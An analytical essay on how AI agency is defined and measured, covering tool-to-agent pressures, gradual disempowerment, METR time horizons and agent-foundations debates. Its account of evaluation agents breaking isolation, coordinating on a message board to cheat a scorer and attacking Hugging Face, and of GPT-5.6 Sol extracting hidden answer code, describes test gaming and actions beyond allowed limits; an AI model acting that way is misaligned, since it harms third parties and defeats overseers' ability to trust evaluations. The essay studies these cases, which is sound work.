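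A proposal from 2024 divides agency into four parts: goals, the ability to act, awareness of the situation, and planning. Someone making tea wants the tea, has hands, knows where the kettle is and works out what to do. These parts often come from different sources. When a doctor treats a patient in a coma according to the patient's wishes, the patient supplies the goal and the doctor supplies the rest. A route planner supplies only the plan for a journey that somebody else wants to make.

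An AI planner could similarly be very skilful without having goals of its own, and people could check each part separately. The proposal acknowledges that it may be difficult to train a strong planner without accidentally giving it a goal, and that a developer might give it one on purpose. A simpler problem is that anyone who connects the four parts has an agent again.

### Why people turn tools into agents

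Holden Karnofsky had made a similar case by distinguishing tools from agents. Both calculate which action would score highest, but a tool shows the result to a person, while an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky expected that developers could almost always separate the calculation from the action, as they do in Google Maps, and that advanced AI would be a tool by default.

Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents will outcompete tools, partly for economic reasons. Suppose a program takes five seconds to reach a decision and a person takes another five to approve it. Making the program 100 times faster reduces the total only from 10 seconds to 5.05, while also removing the person reduces it to 0.05. People may also stop adding anything useful. In chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. By about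 2007, teams were increasingly winning because the humans on the opposing team made mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system learns better if it can choose which data to study, how long to think and what to look up. An agent can always behave like a tool by only answering questions, so with enough training it should do at least as well as a tool.

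The economic argument gives more reason to worry than the argument about intelligence. Many of the choices in the argument about intelligence, such as which part of an image to examine closely, have nothing to do with power. A system could make all of them well and still lack what Ngo calls scale. Gwern accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters might slow the adoption of agents, but expects the economic pressure to continue.

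The shift to AI agents in 2025 and 2026 mostly supports this. Companies that had offered language models as chatbots gave them tools and let them work on long projects with little supervision. Redwood Research reports that by July 2026 OpenAI was launching tens of thousands of agents for a single set of experiments, far too many for people to approve each action. The shift also shows that the 2024 proposal was right that the parts are separable. A typical language-model agent combines a model that plans, a goal written in a prompt, and tools for acting. But these parts are also easy to connect, so their separability did little to keep tools from becoming agents. The shift is weaker evidence about goals, because an agent that books a flight doesn't need any goal that outlasts the booking.

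### Processes that outlast the agents in them

Ngo notes that humanity took over the world without a centuries-long plan. Many people each tried to extend their influence a little, by inventing a slightly better tool or exploring a bit further. A group can therefore gain enormous power even if none of its members has large-scale goals, and some researchers think the main risk from AI comes from groups like this.

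*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on people's work. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to listen to them. If AI did the work, the government could tax AI profits instead and would lose that reason.

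Attempts to solve the problem in one part of society can make it worse in another. If the state shares out AI profits among people who have lost their wages, they will have an income but rely on a state that no longer depends on them. Companies that profit from replacing people can also spend some of the money on influencing laws and public opinion.

No AI system in this account has to disobey anyone. A company replaces its staff with AI because its competitors are doing so, and each system does the task it was given. This directly challenges Carlsmith's reason for focusing on agents that seek power. A system's current power does little to limit the harm if people keep giving it more. People may also notice the problem and still be unable to correct it, because those who hold back will tend to lose out to those who don't.

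Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, writes about *agent-agnostic processes*, which keep running no matter which agents take part. Kulveit and colleagues quote his example of a "production web", from a 2023 paper with Stuart Russell. Companies automate their work to speed it up, then prefer to trade with other automated companies because those are faster too. Eventually the companies form a closed loop in which neither production nor consumption gives them a reason to protect human well-being. If the managers of one company refused to join, another company could take its place, much as the backup in Filan's example would have won the chess game anyway.

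These accounts lead to predictions that an agent-based account doesn't. If developers learned to build AI systems that always did what their owners intended, Carlsmith's third premise would be false and his argument would fail. Kulveit and colleagues predict that human influence could keep shrinking even then, and they suggest ways to measure this, such as AI's share of national income and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. Critch's account implies that shutting down or retraining one participant will change little.

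A process that isn't an agent can also resist people's attempts to stop it, without planning to. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics because the ones that survive treatment multiply. Similarly, if a country limits automation, production may move to countries that don't. Carlsmith is right, though, that an agent can resist more cleverly, by anticipating what people will do.

*Gradual disempowerment* still assumes that AI will become good enough to replace most people, since states and companies would otherwise go on needing them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If Gwern is right, the systems that replace people will probably be agents, and the companies and states that compete to use them are also agents, since they pursue goals. But the scenario doesn't require an AI whose goals conflict with its owner's.

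### When does the category become too wide?

The broadest proposal of this kind is to talk about *outcome influencing systems*, which use their capabilities to bring about outcomes they prefer. The term covers AI systems, people, companies and governments. Capabilities include skills, knowledge and access to resources, so an unintelligent organisation with a lot of money can be as capable as an intelligent one with little. The term is useful because it lets us ask the same questions about an AI company as about its AI, such as what it prefers and who could stop it.

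The term "outcome influencing system" also covers Filan's bottle cap. The proposal accepts this, but distinguishes the cap by its extremely fragile capabilities (it can't put itself back on, for example). But then you learn almost nothing about what something will do from knowing that it is an outcome influencing system. You also need to know how well its capabilities carry over to new circumstances, and Flint's idea of an optimizing system already includes something like this.

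Agent-agnostic processes have a milder version of the same problem. The category is too wide to be useful unless it comes with a mechanism that explains why a process would grow. A traffic jam can last for hours while every car in it is replaced, but nobody considers it a takeover risk. The production web is more worrying because companies that join it gain an advantage over those that don't, so it tends to grow. Researchers could check whether this is happening by measuring how fast automated companies grow and how much they trade with each other.

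### Who attacked Hugging Face?

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a difficult test to measure its models' hacking skills. It intended the agents to work in isolation, but the evaluation organisation METR (2026) counted roughly 1,200 that found a way to communicate. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood Research learned about the agents’ reasons. One agent decided that it couldn't solve its task legitimately and set up a message board, where others soon worked out a general way to cheat. But they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would fail them if it was clear that they had cheated. Agents most often joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick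 it.

The agents therefore attacked another company mostly to pass a test that people had set. This resembles instrumental convergence, but Ngo expects dangerous power-seeking from agents with large-scale goals, and here a small goal was enough to lead to an attack. The agents showed little sign of wanting power over people, and Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

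The model's weights alone don't explain why some agents joined the attack and others didn't, which counts against treating the model itself as the agent. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on several models, and most of them never used the message board. Of those that did, about 500 stayed out of the attack. An internal OpenAI model that the investigators call "highly persistent" was behind most of the activity, while GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5%. Persistence may well be part of the explanation, and further training might reduce it. The investigation covered only one week and excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, although agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May.

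The group is a better candidate, because it did things that no member could have done alone. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), the agent that created the board passed its work to a successor with more computing resources when its own were running out. The successor assigned jobs to other agents, and the group developed its own management rules. Some agents ended their own runs to get information about the scorer for the rest. We can predict this better by assuming that the group wants to know how the scorer works than by assuming that each agent wants a good score, although some of the agents may have thought they had already failed.

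It makes more sense to treat the evaluation as part of the group's surroundings, which OpenAI should have designed better, than as part of the agent. The group changed its methods as it learned what worked, whereas nothing suggests that the evaluation adapted to help the attack succeed. The evaluation did supply the tasks, the budgets and the reason to worry about the scorer, and a clear explanation of how the scoring worked might have removed the main motive for the attack. By the test of retargetability, part of the goal was therefore in the evaluation. But the same reasoning would make a warm lamp next to a thermostat part of the thermostat.

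The group was also partly agent-agnostic, since its work continued under a new leader when the first ran short of resources. But it might not have formed if OpenAI had used a less persistent model. The attack suggests that dividing AI into separate agents may not make it safe, because OpenAI had separated these agents and they found one another anyway. Drexler's services would be narrower and have less reason to look for partners, but their safety would still depend on keeping them apart.

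## What does a formal definition gain and lose against a functional one?

Regulators have to decide which systems their rules cover, and evaluators what to measure, before there is a settled account of agency. Most of them use functional definitions in ordinary language, which people can apply after reading about a product or trying it out. These are much easier to use than the mathematical definitions, but they contain vague words, and whether a system meets the definition sometimes depends on a single word.

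### Scales for AI agents

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, list four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency:

- *Underspecification* is how far the system can achieve a goal without instructions on how to do it.
- *Directness of impact* is how far its actions affect the world without a person in between.
- *Goal-directedness* is how far it acts as if someone had designed or trained it for a quantifiable objective.
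- *Long-term planning* is how far it makes decisions that depend on one another, or predictions about the distant future.

Someone who uses a search engine for a literature review still has to choose the queries, read the papers and write the text. WebGPT, an early language model that could browse the web, did some of this when given only the topic, so it had more agency than a search engine. Chan and colleagues use the word "agency" partly to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do, but insist that people remain responsible for any harm.

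They also say that many factory robots are highly autonomous but have no agency, because the robots work only inside a factory and affect only the product. But confinement isn't one of the four characteristics. A welding robot affects the world directly and has a quantifiable objective, though one could exclude it for following detailed instructions and making no long-term plans. If confinement is enough to rule out agency, AlphaGo has none either, even though it chooses its own moves and looks far ahead.

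*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) replaces the characteristics with four scales, each from 0 to 5. The table gives one of the paper's examples for each scale.

| Dimension | What it measures | Example | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | How much the system does without outside direction or control | Waymo's self-driving car | 4 |
| Efficacy | How much it can change its surroundings, and how consequential those surroundings are | AlphaGo | 1 |
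| Goal complexity | How well it can break a goal into sub-goals and balance them | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 4 |
| Generality | How wide a range of tasks it can do | ChatGPT-3.5 | 3 |

AlphaGo gets 1 for efficacy because it acts only on a simulated board, while the car gets 4 because it moves among people and other vehicles. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that a system at level 1 for autonomy might need only periodic review, and one at level 4 might need continuous monitoring and a way to override it. They also point out that new tools can change a model's levels, so a rating applies to a system as people use it, not to the model alone.

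The word "task" is vague here. A system at level 1 for autonomy can do a single automated task, and a system at level 5 can do all tasks without oversight. A thermostat has one task and does it without oversight, so it fits both descriptions, though Kasirzadeh and Gabriel surely wouldn't give it a 5. They adapted the scale from one for self-driving cars, where "all tasks" means everything a driver does, but a general-purpose system has no comparable set of tasks.

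The scales also treat setting a goal and choosing the means as steps towards more agency, but people may not give the two equal weight. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people to rate from 0 to 100 how far a user and an AI had each caused a theft from bank accounts. The user averaged 82 and the AI 62 when the user ordered the AI to hack the accounts, but 51 and 80 when the user asked only for money and the AI decided to hack them. Having the AI choose the goal as well made no significant difference. Participants were reacting to invented stories, not making legal rulings, but a law that held users responsible whenever they had set the goal might conflict with many people's views of who was to blame.

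### What counts as general, or as inference?

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) turned these frameworks into tests for inclusion in a catalogue of 30 products. For example, a system must be general-purpose, have write access to a computer, and be able to make at least three calls to software tools by itself. The index leaves out GitHub Copilot because it only does coding, but includes Claude Code because it can do other kinds of work by writing code. This distinction is shaky, since any coding agent that can run its own programs can do other work to some extent.

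The index covers only products that the public can use, so it would leave out the internal OpenAI model involved in the Hugging Face attack, however agentic that model was. This limit is reasonable for a catalogue, but a law that adopted it would have a serious gap.

Article 3 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) defines an AI system, a wider category than an AI agent, as a machine-based system designed to operate with some autonomy. It must also have explicit or implicit objectives, and it "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" that can influence its surroundings. It may adapt after deployment, but doesn't have to.

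Whether a system counts as AI depends mostly on the word "infers". The European Commission's guidance of February 2025, which isn't legally binding, excludes a chess program that searches ahead and scores positions by rules its programmers wrote, because it hasn't learned from data. But the guidance includes early expert systems, which hadn't learned from data either and diagnosed illnesses by applying rules that doctors had supplied. A chess program with the same search would presumably count if it scored positions with a trained neural network, as the best programs now do. A regulator would have to draw the same line for a program that schedules operations in a hospital, where mistakes could harm people.

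Businesses often use "agentic AI" more narrowly. Benthall and Clark (2025), in *Validity Is What You Need*, define it as a way of delivering multi-step AI tools to companies. This definition excludes a robot that explores the deep sea alone and collects unknown species. Benthall and Clark note that the classic textbook definition, a system that senses and acts to achieve goals, is too broad. It already covers ordinary chatbots, because developers train them to maximize users' approval.

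### Measuring agency in hours

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest estimating the complexity of a system's goals from how long people would take to do the same tasks. METR's *time horizon* is a similar measure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then runs a model on each task several times and fits a curve to the results:

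$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs, $h$ is the model's time horizon, and $\beta$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is 2 hours and $\beta$ is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task, a 50% chance for a two-hour task and a 20% chance for an eight-hour task.

The horizon isn't how long a model can work by itself. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model has an even chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 always succeeded at a third of the tasks of about that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

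As Levine notes, the time horizon lets us track agency without defining a goal or a belief. But somebody still has to decide what counts as success, which caused trouble when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had tested with the same basic software. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

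METR calculated the time horizon in three ways. The last column of the table gives the assumption behind each.

| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The goal is to solve the task as its designers intended |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Cheating reveals nothing about what the model could do |
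| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given | The goal is to pass the test by any means |

The model's behaviour was the same each time, but the largest estimate is about 24 times the smallest. If time horizons double every four months, that gap equals about a year and a half of progress. The Decoder points out that the choice also determines whether GPT-5.6 Sol ranks below or far above Claude Mythos Preview, which had a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers none of the three figures robust. Only five of its 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, and excluding the cheating left it with no data on several informative long tasks.

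The scoring rule therefore defines the goal, which the formula leaves undefined. The right rule depends on the question. Cheating should count as failure if the question is how much work to hand over to the model. But if the concern is that the model will get past obstacles people have put in its way, the successful cheats are of more interest, because they are examples of it doing so. Counting them as failures also doesn't show that the model couldn't have solved those tasks honestly, so the 11.3 hours reflect what the model was inclined to do as well as what it could do. Everitt and colleagues designed their block-building tests to separate the two.

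### What each kind of definition costs

The great advantage of a formula is that people can prove things about it, including that it has a serious flaw. Leike and Hutter could show how much universal intelligence depends on the reference machine only because the measure is a formula. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale for generality may have a similar flaw. Level 4 requires a system to succeed across the majority of human cognitive domains. If we count letters, poems, reports and speeches as four domains, a model that can only write looks more general than if we count them as one. Splitting outcomes unevenly distorts optimization power in the same way, but the generality scale has no list of domains, so nobody can calculate how large the effect is there.

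A formula also makes people state their assumptions. To calculate maximum entropy goal-directedness, you have to write down a utility function and the variables it depends on, and anyone who disagrees can change them and recalculate. METR has to choose tasks and a scoring rule, and it explains both, but readers who see only a number of hours on a chart can easily miss them.

The disadvantage is that the mathematics doesn't determine these choices, so somebody has to make them. Even after they are made, the calculation may be impossible, as it is for universal intelligence, or impractical. For example, MacDermott and colleagues' measure requires trying out other policies, which nobody would allow in a working hospital.

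A precise definition can still be uninformative. Benthall and Clark observe that there are many trivial ways to satisfy the Bellman equation, the standard condition for choosing actions that maximize reward over time, just as any behaviour maximizes some utility function.

People can apply functional definitions now, but the results may not extend to new kinds of system or task. In a list of the time horizon's limitations published by METR (2026), one of the metric's main authors reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer visually. He puts Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a similar gap within software and research, where data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI suggest that the tasks it can do in real work are much shorter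 than METR's tests imply.

METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A time horizon based on tasks that software can check would not have predicted this failure.

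A theorem holds only under its stated conditions, so one can check whether a system meets them, whereas people usually find the limits of a functional measure by trying it.

### The seven cases compared

Few of the people who proposed these definitions discussed all seven cases, so many of the verdicts below come from applying their wording.

| Definition | Thermostat | Ball in a valley | Bottle cap | Tree | Chess engine | Company | Language-model agent | What the verdicts depend on |
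|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky: improbable results that a goal helps to predict | Borderline | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The default distribution and the observer's knowledge |
| Flint: optimizing system | Yes, with its room | Weakly | No | Yes | Yes, with its game | Unclear | Yes, during a task | The variables and target states |
| Hubinger and colleagues: internal search | No | No | No | No | Yes | Probably | Perhaps, with its notes | The system's boundary and what counts as an explicit objective |
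| Dennett: intentional stance | Barely | No | No | Barely | Yes | Yes | Yes | How well other explanations predict |
| Barandiaran and colleagues: norms of its own | No | No | No | Yes | No | Arguably | No | Whether the system maintains itself |
| Kenton and colleagues: adapts to what its actions cause | Only with its designer | No | Only with its maker | Perhaps, with natural selection | Only with its programmers | Yes | Unclear | The variables in the graph and what counts as a mechanism |
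| MacDermott and colleagues: goal-directedness | Yes, with a heater | No | No | Probably | Yes | Probably | Probably | The utility function and the range of trials |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: four scales | Mostly low | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Mostly low | Not covered | Middling to high | What counts as a task or a domain |
| EU AI Act: AI system | No | No | No | No | Only if it learned from data | No | Yes | What "infers" means |

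Companies are a difficult case for several of these definitions. A company would change its prices if its customers changed, so it is an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition. Flint's definition is harder to apply because profit has no target level at which a company would stop. A company also replaces its staff and goes bankrupt if it fails, which resembles the self-maintenance that Barandiaran and colleagues require, though the law, rather than the company itself, draws its boundary. The two definitions written for AI governance cover the AI systems inside a company but not the company itself, even if those systems make nearly all its decisions. A regulator worried about gradual disempowerment would need a broader definition.

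Most of the definitions at least partly include the language-model agent, but they don't all have the same implications. If it is an optimizing system, we should expect it to recover when something gets in its way. If it is an AI system under Article 3, the Act applies to it, but we can't predict its behavior from that classification.

### Choosing a definition

The choice between a formal and a functional definition depends first on what the user can observe. A regulator may have only a company's documents, which are enough to count tool calls but not to measure goal-directedness. A developer who can retrain a model and run it in altered environments can try the tests that Kenton and MacDermott propose.

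Which mistake is worse also matters. If a reporting rule wrongly covers a chess program, somebody fills in an unnecessary form, but if it wrongly leaves out an internal agent that can hack other companies, outsiders may not learn about the agent until it hacks one. Vague wording that errs towards inclusion is therefore tolerable in a rule that only requires a report, but much less so in one that bans a product.

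A good definition should classify a system the same way unless something relevant changes. But people can change the classification by splitting a domain into four, redrawing a causal graph or advertising a general agent as a coding tool. Companies have a motive to advertise an agent this way if it exempts them from a law, so a legal test should be based on what a system can do, not on how its maker describes it. Staufer and colleagues try to do this by judging products on what they can do in practice.

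For most practical purposes, it seems best to use a broad functional definition to decide which systems to examine, and formal measures to test particular claims about them. Evaluators should publish results under more than one scoring rule when the choice of rule greatly changes them, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

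## Should these concepts be studied for their own sake or for what they help us predict?

Regulators can write workable rules without knowing what agency is, but researchers who want to make very capable AI safe disagree about whether they can do the same. Some think a theory of agency has to come before safe design. Others think the existing theory is mostly good enough, and that only particular problems, such as how to build an AI that accepts correction, are still confusing. Others would define agency to fit whichever danger they want to predict, or treat it as one of several ways to study what shapes the future.

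### Theory before engineering

*Agent foundations* is the mathematical study of what agents are and how they reason. Much of it began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded. MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (2018) describes the aim as *deconfusion*, which means making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

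One of its examples is infinity. If 8 plus infinity is infinity, subtracting infinity from both sides seems to prove that 8 is 0, and even the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about this. Georg Cantor's later work on infinite sets makes the mistake easy to see, even for a student who is not as good a mathematician as Cantor. If you start with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on and remove every number above 8, eight numbers are left, but if you remove all of them, none are left. You removed infinitely many numbers both times, so "infinity minus infinity" has no single answer.

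MIRI suspects that today's concept of optimization is too imprecise for anyone to aim a very powerful AI safely. Some dangers seem to begin only when a system reasons about the real world and not just a game board, but it's hard to define reasoning about the real world. A hunter-gatherer who thinks spirits fill the forest has a very inaccurate picture of reality, but he is still reasoning about the real world in a way that a chess program isn't.

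Alex Altair, in *Agent foundations*, argues that his own research doesn't need experiments at present. He is fairly sure that some concepts, such as that of an agent that accepts correction, match real divisions in nature, and he expects to find them by proving theorems. His model is computability theory, the mathematics of what computers can and can't calculate, which Alan Turing worked out in 1936, before general-purpose electronic computers existed. Altair thinks people in the time of Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers in the nineteenth century, could also have worked it out. He doubts that Archimedes could have, because nothing in his life would have suggested the idea of a computing machine. Altair believes that researchers today, like people in Babbage's time, have seen enough examples to develop the theory they need, in this case a theory of agents.

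A reader pointed out that Turing was trying to solve a problem in pure mathematics, and that his practical work on computers came later. If so, his example shows that thought alone can produce a useful theory, but not that people can produce one on demand for AI safety.

Not everyone in agent foundations believes agency is a real kind of thing. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) quotes Abram Demski as doubting that there is any "true rationality out there in the world", or even a true notion of intelligence. He does the research because he is still confused, and he thinks AI safety is fairly hopeless while people remain so confused.

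### How much would the theory have to do?

Rice and Manheim distinguish four reasons for doing this research, which require different amounts of success:

- *Incidental utility.* It improves our understanding of some safety problems, such as failures that come from flawed ways of making decisions.
- *Deconfusion.* It helps people to think clearly about agents, even if nobody ever finishes a theory.
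- *Precise specification.* It produces a theory exact enough for people to build at least one safe AI from the ground up.
- *Prediction.* It produces a theory exact enough to work out roughly what any given AI will do, including a neural network that nobody understands.

Prediction is much harder than precise specification. For example, a programmer can write a program and prove that it will halt, but no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program will. However, a safe design is useful only if developers adopt it, and they currently train agents by methods that produce networks nobody fully understands. If powerful AI is built with those methods, a theory of how to build a different kind of system will come too late to help.

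John Wentworth, whose goal is prediction, compares the theory he wants to statistical mechanics. Physicists could in principle calculate how a gas behaves from the quantum mechanics of its particles, but in practice they need statistical mechanics, which lets them predict the gas's pressure and temperature without following each particle.

Rice and Manheim also collect objections. Rohin Shah expects the theories to remain too imprecise to support further layers of theory. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, suspects that the details of good reasoning are messy. Daniel Dewey, who assessed the research for the funder Open Philanthropy, observed that AIXI doesn't seem to have been applicable to real AI systems. Wei Dai worried instead that progress might make AI more capable sooner, and cited this as a reason for giving up his own work on decision theory. Dewey's and Dai's objections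 can't both be very strong for the same piece of research, because a theory too impractical to make AI safer would probably also be too impractical to speed up AI development.

### Is information theory the right precedent?

A critic said that science without experiments almost always fails. In response, a reader of Altair's essay listed concepts that people had reached largely by thinking, including information theory, which Claude Shannon published in 1948. It's an attractive precedent because Shannon gave the vague word "information" a formula and proved things that engineers needed to know.

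Suppose a weather station reports sun half the time, cloud a quarter of the time, and rain and snow an eighth of the time each. A code with two binary digits for each kind of weather uses 2 bits per report. A better code is 0 for sun, 10 for cloud, 110 for rain and 111 for snow, which uses an average of

$$\tfrac12\times1+\tfrac14\times2+\tfrac18\times3+\tfrac18\times3=1.75\text{ bits}$$

Shannon's formula for the information in a report also gives 1.75 bits, and he proved that no code that preserves every report can have a shorter average length. An engineer who has found this code can stop looking for a better one. A comparable theorem about agents might set a limit on how reliably a system with a given amount of memory can pursue a goal.

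In *A Mathematical Theory of Value*, Qian (2026) tries to repeat Shannon's success. Qian defines value as the rate at which an agent turns a physical resource into progress towards its goal. An axiom about scale then forces the measure to be a logarithm, roughly because only a logarithm increases by the same amount each time a quantity doubles. For example, ln 2 − ln 1 and ln 200 − ln 100 are both about 0.69. This is a respectable way to derive a formula, but it can't show that the axiom is true of real agents. The measure also depends on the agent's goal, so anyone applying it to a neural network must first find out the network's goal.

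Shannon's theory worked less well when people applied it to minds. *Information Theory for Agents in Artificial Intelligence, Psychology, and Economics* describes how many psychologists felt they had discovered a deep truth. In early experiments, people's average response time seemed to rise in proportion to their uncertainty in bits. For example, if someone has to press the button under whichever light comes on, going from two lights to four adds one bit, as does going from four to eight, so both changes should add the same delay. Donald Laming published a sophisticated theory of this kind in 1968, but in 2001 he wrote, "This idea does not work."

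Psychologists can still use Shannon's mathematics to analyse data, whether or not they think of a person as a communication system. So information theory supports Altair's hopes in engineering, where it established limits that nobody can beat, but in psychology it supports the more modest view that a concept can be useful for analysis without describing what the mind really is.

Altair's critic also complained that people remember the elegant mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the rest. The reader who defended Altair replied that most experiments are forgettable too, and that a few great successes can justify many failures. The critic answered that experiments at least let scientists rule out theories. Another reader compared agent foundations to string theory, which physicists have struggled to test.

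Altair replied that he constantly worries whether his assumptions match reality and wants a theory that makes testable predictions about current AI systems. After more than three years, he didn't yet have one to test. This is reasonable for a young research project, but it doesn't help an outsider tell a project that will succeed from one that won't.

Another reader did predict from theory that language models, without further training, would be reasonably good at predicting the output of random programs, with shorter programs counting for more. Apparently they are. The critics were asking for this kind of test, though the reader called the evidence "very loose", and it concerns learning more than agency.

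### Are we really confused about agency?

*We are confused about agency* objects to the sentence in its title, which people in agent foundations often repeat, partly to show that they belong. The author, who works in the field, is about 65% confident that "confused" is the wrong word, because statistics, economics, game theory and computer science already share many powerful ideas about agents. Agency may be like life, which has some general principles, such as evolution, but works through many different mechanisms. A biologist can study how cells divide without a formula that separates living things from everything else.

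On this view, researchers should work on the confusions that matter for safety, such as what it would mean for people to be able to read what an AI has learned, or *corrigibility*, a system's willingness to let others correct it. A commenter on the post calls agents "an empirical cluster" of things that learn and plan to steer towards narrow targets, and doubts that a very precise definition is possible or necessary.

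Another reader tested this with a list of cases. According to the replies, a thermostat is a very weak agent or not one at all. A nematode worm, Amazon and Claude are agents, but evolution isn't. Treating the United Kingdom as an agent is only sometimes useful, and treating humanity over the last thousand years as one almost never is. Most of these verdicts are plausible, but no rule is given that could support someone who thought Amazon and the United Kingdom should get the same answer. The verdict on humanity shows why a cluster built around agents may be of little use for studying a whole economy.

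One commenter objects that researchers already have a theory, but it has anomalies. Expected utility theory works for ideal agents but gives poor guidance about agents that have limited computing power or have to reason about themselves. Physicists before Einstein could also have defended their equations for space and time by pointing out that they made accurate predictions. The commenter thinks people should study the clearest anomalies because they are clues to a better theory.

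The post's author replied that there may be no neat theory of *bounded* agents, meaning agents with limited time and memory, and that perhaps different theories suit different aspects of them. Someone else argued that a theory of bounded agents should turn into the theory of ideal agents as the limits disappear, much as Einstein's equations turn into Newton's at low speeds. That seems right for any such theory but, as the post's author answered, it doesn't show that one exists.

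So neither side has shown much about whether a better theory exists. It's also hard to tell from how confused people feel. One reader gave the example of biologists after Linnaeus, who could classify species and might have felt that they understood them, though they didn't know about evolution. People can also stay confused about something that has no hidden essence. Walden (2018), in *Nature, agency, and the nature of agency*, argues that agency is an "essentially contested kind" like art. People have long disagreed about what counts as art, and few expect a theorem to settle the question.

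Calling a claim confused can also be a way to avoid answering it. MIRI lists several claims people made about AI in 1998 that it now regards as confused. One was that an AI intelligent enough to kill everyone would be intelligent enough to see that it shouldn't. Müller and Cannon defended a more careful version of this in 2021, and Häggström needed an argument, not just a clearer concept, to answer them. Another was that the economy is already superintelligent. That may be a bad reason to ignore AI, but researchers who study gradual disempowerment take seriously the idea that economies can steer the future in ways their members don't want.

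### Starting from the danger

One way to define agency is to start from a particular argument about risk and work out what agency would have to be for that argument to hold. Researchers who study goal-directedness call this working backwards. Working forwards means starting from intuitions about which systems have goals, making them precise, and then checking whether the arguments about risk still hold.

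One researcher tried working backwards from an argument to the property it relies on, but gave up. He took the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's argument that an AI with goals will improve itself, because a better AI is more likely to achieve them. The argument relies on only one property, that the AI does things that clearly help it reach its goals. But that is just the ordinary idea of goal-directedness that the researcher had started with.

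The best objection to looking for one fundamental property of agency is that agency might be a loose collection of traits. Nobody has a formal definition of a table or a democracy, and people can still learn a lot about both. Researchers can choose which traits to include in agency according to what they want to explain, which philosophers call *conceptual engineering*. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern works in a similar way on causation. He starts with a core idea and the puzzles philosophers have raised about it, then adjusts the mathematics to suit a particular kind of problem, even if the result departs from ordinary language.

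Applied to AI, the proposal has four steps:

1. Assume that people could build AI systems that are dangerous in a way that intuitively involves agency.
2. Work out what kinds of thinking those systems would have in common, such as making long-term plans.
3. Look for traits that add a lot to the danger but little to what the systems can do.
4. Design training that prevents those traits from developing.

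The researcher who had given up working backwards agreed with most of this, but thought that the field was still at the third step.

Ngo's list of six features is a good place to look for such traits. Scale is promising, because a program that books flights has to plan and adapt but gains nothing from having goals about the next century. Persistence, which isn't on Ngo's list, is a harder case. It may have contributed to the Hugging Face attack, but it also does much to make an agent useful on long projects, so developers would be much less willing to give it up than goals about the distant future.

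*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) defines agency in a similar way. It describes three "pillars of agency", one of which is goal-directedness, and claims that an AI needs all three to pose the dangers it discusses. If so, developers could prevent those dangers by restricting any one pillar. The claim is useful partly because an AI that lacked one of the pillars and still caused the same kind of catastrophe would refute it.

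Starting from the danger also keeps irrelevant intuitions from determining how a concept is defined. For example, Barandiaran and colleagues' requirement that an agent have norms of its own would exclude the agents that attacked Hugging Face. But researchers must choose the right danger in advance. A safety team that looked only for large-scale goals would have missed the small-scale goal behind that attack.

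### When uranium "wants" to explode

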